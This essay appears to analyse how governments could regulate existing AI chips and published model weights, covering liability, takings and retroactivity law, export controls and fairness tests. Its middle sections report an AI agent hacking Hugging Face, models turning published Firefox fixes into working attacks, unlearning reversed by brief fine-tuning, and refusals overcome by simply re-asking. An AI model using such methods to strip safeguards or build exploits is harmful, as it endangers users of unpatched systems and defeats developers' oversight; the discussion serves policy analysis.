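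The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as if it had manufactured it, so a business that removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could not simply blame the original developer. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

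No court has yet applied the new directive to a modified model. The closest American test involved a hosted chatbot service, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the company to proceed after the death of a teenage user. Liability could encourage businesses to test the models they deploy, but as Gomes points out, it does not address misuse by people who are not running a business.

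### How the risk from an old model changes

The danger posed by a published model can rise or fall even though its weights stay the same. It can rise, for example, as people get better at using models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the browser maker's rapid progress in finding security flaws partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them. Attackers could use similar methods with a model they downloaded a year ago.

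Further training can quickly make a release-day safety test out of date, as happened with Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government testers found in July 2026 that K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so in about 20. Three months later, Moonshot had trained a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the same base. On the company's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for K3. K3.1 Pro received substantially more post-training computation, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A small group probably could not have afforded this, but another large company could have done the same with K3's public weights.

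The danger from public weights can also fall, because defenders usually get stronger models first. Mozilla had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Once users install those fixes, a weaker public model cannot exploit the same flaws.

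How much time defenders get depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. AISI compared the two in July 2026, using 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models performed like hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

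Other measurements broadly agree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of a hosted model four months older and the overall ability of one six months older. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can train their models on material similar to the public tests. Defenders may therefore have somewhat more time than the smallest estimates suggest.

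The head start helps only if people install the fixes quickly. Attackers can work backwards from a published fix, and models have made this much easier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the code for these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. If H100s rent for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 buys 400 chip-hours, so a seven-chip machine could produce roughly one such attack every two or three days. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows.

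Experts disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders or attackers more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent hacked it in July. Delangue, its chief executive, argues that the same systems can stop many other attacks. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since a technology company can patch its systems much faster than a hospital can.

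Some harms can't be fixed with anything like a software patch. A fake nude image, for example, is just as harmful a year later. For biological weapons, Petropoulos and colleagues recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need whether they used an old model or a new one. Governments can introduce this screening without knowing who has downloaded which models.

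### What developers can do only before release

Before publishing the weights, a developer can test the model, leave dangerous material out of its training data, and try to make its safeguards hard to remove.

In a staged release, a developer offers a hosted version first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model, because its hacking skills had grown faster than the company expected. Moonshot waited 12 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If testing reveals a serious problem before then, the developer can fix it for every user or cancel the release of the weights.

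Two weeks is short compared with the four to seven months that defenders might otherwise get. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. Z.ai went ahead with GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI later used to build the Firefox attacks. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Fine-tuning a model this way is a better test than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, but as more capable models become public, comparing new models with available ones will justify riskier releases. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. They want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models and limit some weights to verified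 users.

Removing dangerous training data might prevent a model from learning a skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving out material related to cyberattacks. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the company's hacking tasks, while the released version solved 81% and failed twice as many. But without the cuts, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those points. Moonshot had already trained the base model, so it could presumably change only the later training. Much of hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have.

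Filtering training data seems to work better for biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering is most durable when developers remove material from a whole scientific field. It works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests, and whether it helps against hacking is still unclear. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, so the details of the method matter.

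O'Brien's 2025 experiment gives the most encouraging result. The researchers filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which used less than 1% of the training computation. The model remained resistant to learning the missing knowledge even when they trained it on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

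Developers can also train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning) or to keep its safeguards through later fine-tuning. Results so far are poor. In 2025 Che and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of further training. AISI reported in 2026 that recent open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers usually got past this by asking again.

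Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing one take a lot of computation. The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP would help protect a safeguard that took more than that to remove, because most attackers would need a cluster that inspectors could monitor. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the largest attack in O'Brien's experiment used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An attacker could use 8,000 times as much computation and still stay within the cap.

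## Is it lawful and fair to change the rules for things people already own?

Governments can usually restrict what people do from now on with things they already own. They have much less freedom to punish people for acts committed before a rule existed, and they generally have to compensate the owners if they take the property itself. The closest court cases concern guns, raisins and eagle feathers, so applying them to chips and weights involves some guesswork.

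### Past conduct and future conduct

Suppose a law takes effect in January 2028. It could treat older chips and models in several ways:

- It could jail people who trained a large model in 2026, when this was legal. The US Constitution forbids criminal laws of this kind.
- It could fine a developer for having published weights in 2024. American courts would not read the law this way unless Congress had clearly said that it covered past releases.
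- It could require anyone who has a large cluster in 2028 to hold a licence. This regulates present conduct, even if the owner bought the chips in 2022.

The main American test for whether a law is retroactive comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, a 1994 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Stevens. He asked whether the law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". Barbara Landgraf left her job in 1986 after a colleague harassed her. In 1991, while her case was on appeal, Congress gave victims of such harassment a right to damages, but the court held that she could not use the new law. A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. A ban on gambling harms a person who is halfway through building a casino, but it governs only future gambling. A company that bought H100s and expected to run them freely is in a similar position.

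Congress can still pass retroactive civil laws if it says so clearly. One good reason to do so, which Stevens mentions, is to stop people from getting around a new law just before it passes. That would support setting the cut-off date for exempt chips before the law's enactment. Agencies have less freedom, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 1988 case about hospital payments that they cannot make retroactive rules without authorisation from Congress.

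EU law protects "legitimate expectations". The EU may make a law retroactive only exceptionally, when the law's purpose demands it and the law respects those expectations. To rely on this principle, a business normally needs precise assurances from the authorities, and it cannot complain about a change that a prudent trader would have foreseen. In the *Mulder* case of 1988, the EU had paid a Dutch farmer to stop selling milk for five years, then refused him a production quota because he had produced no milk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for him. A chip buyer would have a comparable claim only if officials had promised that the rules would stay the same.

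### When a government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This applies whenever it takes land, and the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that it applies to movable goods too. Under a scheme to stabilise prices, raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one season. The Horne family turned the government's trucks away, and officials fined them about $680,000. The court ruled that the scheme was a taking, even though growers might get back some of the proceeds when the government sold the raisins. It accepted that the government could have limited production without paying growers, even if the limit cost them just as much.

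The court also rejected the government's defense that giving up some raisins was a condition of selling the rest of the crop. So the government probably could not demand a tenth of a cloud company's chips in return for letting it stay in business. The court did leave room for conditions on permits to sell hazardous products such as pesticides, and a government might argue that AI chips belong in that group.

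The U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) shows that a government can ban the sale of things people already own without compensating them. Congress had protected eagles but let people keep, though not sell, feathers they already owned lawfully, and traders in Native American artefacts sued. The court found no taking, because the owners could still keep, transport, give away or bequeath their goods. It relied partly on the precedent of Prohibition, when brewers had to absorb the loss on stocks of drink they could no longer sell.

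The ban covered old feathers partly because nobody could reliably tell them from new ones. A chip's serial number shows its age, so a resale ban on old chips would need another justification, such as their lack of location checks. But the ban would not necessarily have to be the gentlest method available. When the feather traders suggested documents and appraisals instead of a ban, the U.S. Supreme Court said the choice belonged to Congress.

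### A ban on keeping something

Courts disagree about bans on possession, as in the bump-stock cases. Bump stocks make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in 2017, the federal government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Maryland passed its own ban.

Maryland's owners lost their case against the ban. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Lawrence Hogan*, Thacker (2020) wrote for a divided appeals court that the ban was not automatically a taking, because owners did not have to give their devices to the state. Courts require payment when a rule makes land worthless, but the court held that this principle does not extend to movable goods. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan*).

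Owners who challenged the federal rule also lost at first. A trial court dismissed their claim in 2019, reasoning that a government need not pay when it removes dangerous contraband. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021 for a different reason, finding that owners had no established right to keep their bump stocks because the law already restricted machine guns when they bought them (Fed Circuit Blog, *Opinions Orders October 1 2021*, 2021). But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns, which undermined that reasoning.

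The owners' case then resumed, and in June 2026 the judge let Slide Fire, the main manufacturer, seek payment for more than 85,000 destroyed devices (Smith, 2026, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*). Slide Fire claims each was worth $350 to $1,200, which would total about $30 million to $102 million. The judge also let the company seek the cost of destroying them and the lost value of its patents. The ruling was preliminary, so Slide Fire has not yet won any money, and the appeals court could disagree.

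Smith adds that Congress exempted existing machine guns in 1986 partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The evidence is fairly general, mainly a passage in the act about citizens' rights against "uncompensated taking of property". Still, the prospect of paying for millions of chips would give lawmakers a similar reason to exempt them.

### What the cases imply for chips

| Measure | Closest case | Would an American government have to pay? |
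|---|---|---|
| Owner surrenders the chip | *Horne* | Almost certainly |
| Owner moves the chip to a monitored site | None is close | Unclear |
| Regulator slows the chip remotely | *Penn Central* (1978) | Probably not, if the chip stays useful |
| Owner may not resell the chip | *Andrus v. Allard* | Probably not |

An order to move a chip looks like a limit on use, because the owner keeps the title and can still use the chip remotely. But the owner loses physical control, and the court in *Andrus* treated continued possession as crucial. A judge might therefore see a forced move as closer to the raisin case. The government's position would be stronger if owners could choose to move the chips, sell them or break up the cluster.

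Monitoring equipment raises a similar problem for owners whose chips stay in place. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to compensate landlords for making them accept small cable-television boxes on their buildings. It has since said that ordinary safety inspections are generally not takings, so regular inspections carry less legal risk than permanent equipment.

Courts would probably judge remote slowing under the *Penn Central* test. Judges weigh the owner's loss, how much the rule upsets the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Governments usually win. The 80% slowdown that Ma and Forzani simulated would be a severe loss, but the Supreme Court has suggested that even a 95% fall in value is not a total loss.

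Stopping a chip completely is riskier. Under Thacker's reading, its owner would not automatically be paid, but Smith applied the total-loss rule to patents as well as land. A temporary stop might not reduce the risk much. The Supreme Court has allowed a 32-month freeze on building without automatic compensation, but that is more than half the life of a chip that lasts five years.

When the government must pay, it normally owes the market price on the day it takes the item. It does not owe lost business profits. The owner of a used H100 worth $20,000 could claim that sum, but not the rent the chip would have earned. People who had to delete free weights could claim very little, because the files have no market price.

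The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes a similar distinction. A state must pay fair compensation in good time if it deprives people of their possessions, but if it regulates the use of those possessions, it must show that the limits are necessary for the general interest. EU courts also examine whether a less burdensome measure would have worked, so owners there can make an argument that failed in *Andrus*.

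### Should owners bear the loss?

A rule can be lawful and still treat owners unfairly. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman compared three amounts to decide when to pay:

- **G**, the measure's net benefit before counting any effects of paying or refusing to pay
- **S**, the settlement cost, meaning the time and money it takes to work out fair payments
- **D**, the demoralisation cost, meaning the distress of unpaid owners and their sympathisers, plus the investment that disappears because other people fear the same treatment

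The government should drop the measure if the cost of settling compensation claims and the harm from leaving owners uncompensated are both larger than the measure's net benefit. Otherwise, it should pay owners if settling their claims would cost less than the harm from not paying them. The cost of settling claims does not include the payment itself, because the payment only moves money from taxpayers to owners.

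Suppose a government takes 100,000 H100s, and valuing them for compensation would cost $50 million. If it refused to pay, investors would abandon data centres that would have been worth $500 million more than they cost to build. The government should pay, because the valuation costs a tenth of what would be lost. Now suppose it instead requires an update that costs the owners of five million chips $10 per chip in lost computing time. Checking claims would cost $100 per chip, or $500 million in total, while the harm from owners' resentment at not being paid might be valued at $60 million. The government should not pay, and the update is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds $60 million.

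Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, challenged the case for payment in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Kaplow saw a change in the law as one more business risk, like a fall in demand. Owners who expect compensation have no reason to prepare for it. For example, a firm might consider a $100 million cluster that will earn $130 million if the rules stay as they are, but only $40 million if a strict rule arrives. If each outcome is equally likely:

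- Without compensation, the firm expects 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 40 = $85 million, so it does not build.
- With full compensation, it receives $130 million either way, so it builds, and the public pays $90 million if the rule arrives.

Kaplow thought private insurance and diversification could protect owners against losses from rule changes without dulling their incentives the way government compensation does. His argument also applies to exemptions, because sparing owners the rule is a form of compensation. The argument is weaker when the new rule is a mistake, or when a small owner could not have foreseen the rule or spread the risk.

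Kaplow's argument is stronger for firms that had clear warning. The Chinese companies that stocked up on chips in 2023 did so partly because they feared new controls, and compensating them if a later rule affected those chips would reward them for rushing to buy. Michelman's concern applies to a university that bought 32 H100s in 2022, before anyone had seriously proposed collecting them.

A warning should weaken owners' claims only against the kind of rule it described. Otherwise a government could avoid its duty to compensate owners by issuing vague threats. Anyone who has bought chips since the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025 could have expected location checks, but nothing in the bill suggested that owners might have to surrender their chips. A warning does not always defeat a legal claim. Slide Fire knew by February 2018 that the government planned to ban bump stocks, and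 its claim for the destroyed devices has survived so far.

### Are model weights speech?

Rules on weights face an objection that rules on chips mostly avoid, because the First Amendment protects publishing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. Bernstein sued. In 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled that source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, was protected speech, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over it. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, so it is not binding. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

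Later courts agreed that code can be speech but did not always protect it from regulation. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against a website that had posted it because the order targeted what the program did.

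People who want the same protection for weights argue that researchers publish them to share knowledge and let others check their work. A requirement to get a licence before publishing would also resemble the system in *Bernstein*. Opponents argue that weights are closer to a working machine than to an article, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. The judges in *Bernstein* limited their ruling to source code and left out the version that only computers read. How courts will treat weights is still unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of the Character.AI case, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that decision concerned what a model writes, not its weights.

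If *Corley* is the better guide, a government could probably restrict a model because it has a specific dangerous ability more easily than require a licence for every release. Limits on use would be legally safer still, because a ban on using a model to break into computers does not stop anyone from publishing or studying the model.

American export law avoids much of this conflict by exempting published material. Information or software normally counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and exempted published weights. Officials reasoned that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw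 the rule.

Supporters of the exemption point out that a licence is pointless once anyone can download a file. But the exemption also creates an odd incentive to publish, because under the 2025 rule a company might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to the whole world. The exemption has limits. The government once kept control of encryption software even after it was published, and since 2020 its rules have covered gun files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly. Weights are similar to the gun files because a computer can run them without further work, though they have many more harmless uses.

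### Whose rules follow a chip abroad?

The United States claims authority over American goods wherever they are, and over many foreign goods made with American technology. It can therefore require a licence when a company in Malaysia resells an Nvidia chip to one in Thailand. Most countries accept that a state can control what leaves its territory, but are less willing to accept that its control continues after a foreign buyer has paid.

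European governments resisted a similar claim in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain ordered firms to ignore the ban, a Dutch court told an American-owned company to deliver, and Reagan lifted the controls within five months. In May 2025, American officials warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export rules. China threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning, and the Commerce Department softened its wording.

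A Chinese company that obeyed an American order to slow its chips could be breaking Chinese law. Buyers in friendlier countries can object more simply that they bought the chips outright and nobody mentioned a power to restrict them later. China's suspicions of a back door in the H20 show how costly even a rumour of such a power can be. Contracts for future sales could state the conditions in advance.

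Foreign owners would also have weaker legal protection. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected a claim by an Uzbek woman who said that local officials had destroyed her cafeteria at the request of the US embassy next door. The court held that a foreigner without substantial connections to the United States cannot claim compensation for property abroad. A Malaysian cloud company might therefore get nothing for an action that would entitle a Texas company to payment.

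### Limits on open weights and poorer countries

Gomes argues that limits on open weights would do the most harm in countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries have a public cloud region (a group of data centres from which a cloud company serves an area), and only 30 of them have one with AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 regions with AI chips, while the other 28 countries have 52. For most governments, downloading a model and adapting it to local languages and laws is the realistic alternative to depending on a foreign company.

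Falling prices partly weaken this argument. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, so renting access has become much cheaper. Gomes replies that cheap rented access still sends a country's data abroad and does not let it adapt a model for itself.

Gomes also predicts that restrictions would push users towards less visible suppliers. The evidence for this is indirect, such as chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools, and includes no case of a country losing access to open models. Poorer countries could also suffer more from misuse if their hospitals and banks are slower to fix security flaws. The fairest limits would cover only models with a specific dangerous ability and come with subsidised access to monitored computing, which Gomes thinks would keep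 more users within reach of oversight.

Controls on chips can also divide countries. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of their draft treaty, because they think speed and both powers' consent are needed. They expect most other states to join for benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions where these were not enough. But a country with a few hundred chips would be accepting rules it had no vote on, an arrangement even more lopsided than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

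### Five tests for a fair measure

These cases and arguments suggest five tests:

1. **Notice.** The rule should apply to future conduct and give owners time to comply. The cut-off for exempt items can be earlier, to prevent a rush.
2. **Proportion.** The burden should match the danger, and the government should use a lighter measure if one would work.
3. **Appeal.** An independent body should rule before the item loses its value. The bump-stock ban took effect in March 2019 and the Supreme Court overturned it in June 2024, more than five years later. A chip surrendered under a similar order could have reached the end of its useful life. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies obey while they appeal, which is easier to defend for a short suspension than for destruction.
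4. **Payment.** The government should pay when it takes an item or makes it useless, with less for buyers who had a specific warning. It should treat foreign owners in the same way as its own citizens.
5. **Limits on the key-holder.** Stevens warned that legislators might use retroactive laws for "retribution against unpopular groups or individuals". A remote switch creates the same temptation, and someone can use it repeatedly. The law should therefore state in advance what can trigger it, divide control among several holders and require a public record of each use.

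A mild measure might give owners of exported data-centre chips six months to install a location check and require them to report any resale. A severe measure, from Scher and colleagues' draft, would allow clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities.

| Test | Location check and resale report | Monitored sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Passes; the idea has been public since 2025 | Doubtful for large clusters, which have the shortest deadlines |
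| Proportion | Passes if the check reveals only a rough location | Depends on how likely a catastrophe is |
| Appeal | Needs a quick way to correct false alarms | Needs a ruling before the chips move |
| Payment | Little or none | Moving and hosting costs at least |
| Limits on the key-holder | Passes if the update cannot stop the chip | Hard to pass outside the two leading powers |

The location check would be easy to justify in most countries. Its weak point is the update that installs it, because a maker that can add a location check can later add a lock. The law should require a new vote and notice period before anyone uses updates to slow or stop chips.

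Whether a government can justify ordering owners to move their clusters depends mostly on whether the burden is proportionate to the risk. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. If that is roughly right, moving a cluster is a small burden by comparison, especially as owners could keep running existing models. A government that thought the chance was one in a million would struggle to justify the same order when it could inspect the chips where they are.

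Even a government convinced of the danger would have to meet the other tests. A treaty cannot exempt the American government from the Fifth Amendment, so Congress would need to provide money for owners who won their claims. Money would be less help in meeting the test of limits on power. A university in Kenya with 24 H100s would have to move them or give some up under rules that the United States and China could change without Kenya's agreement. A seat on the council for smaller states, or an independent tribunal open to their citizens, would partly address this, but either would make it harder for the two powers to act quickly.
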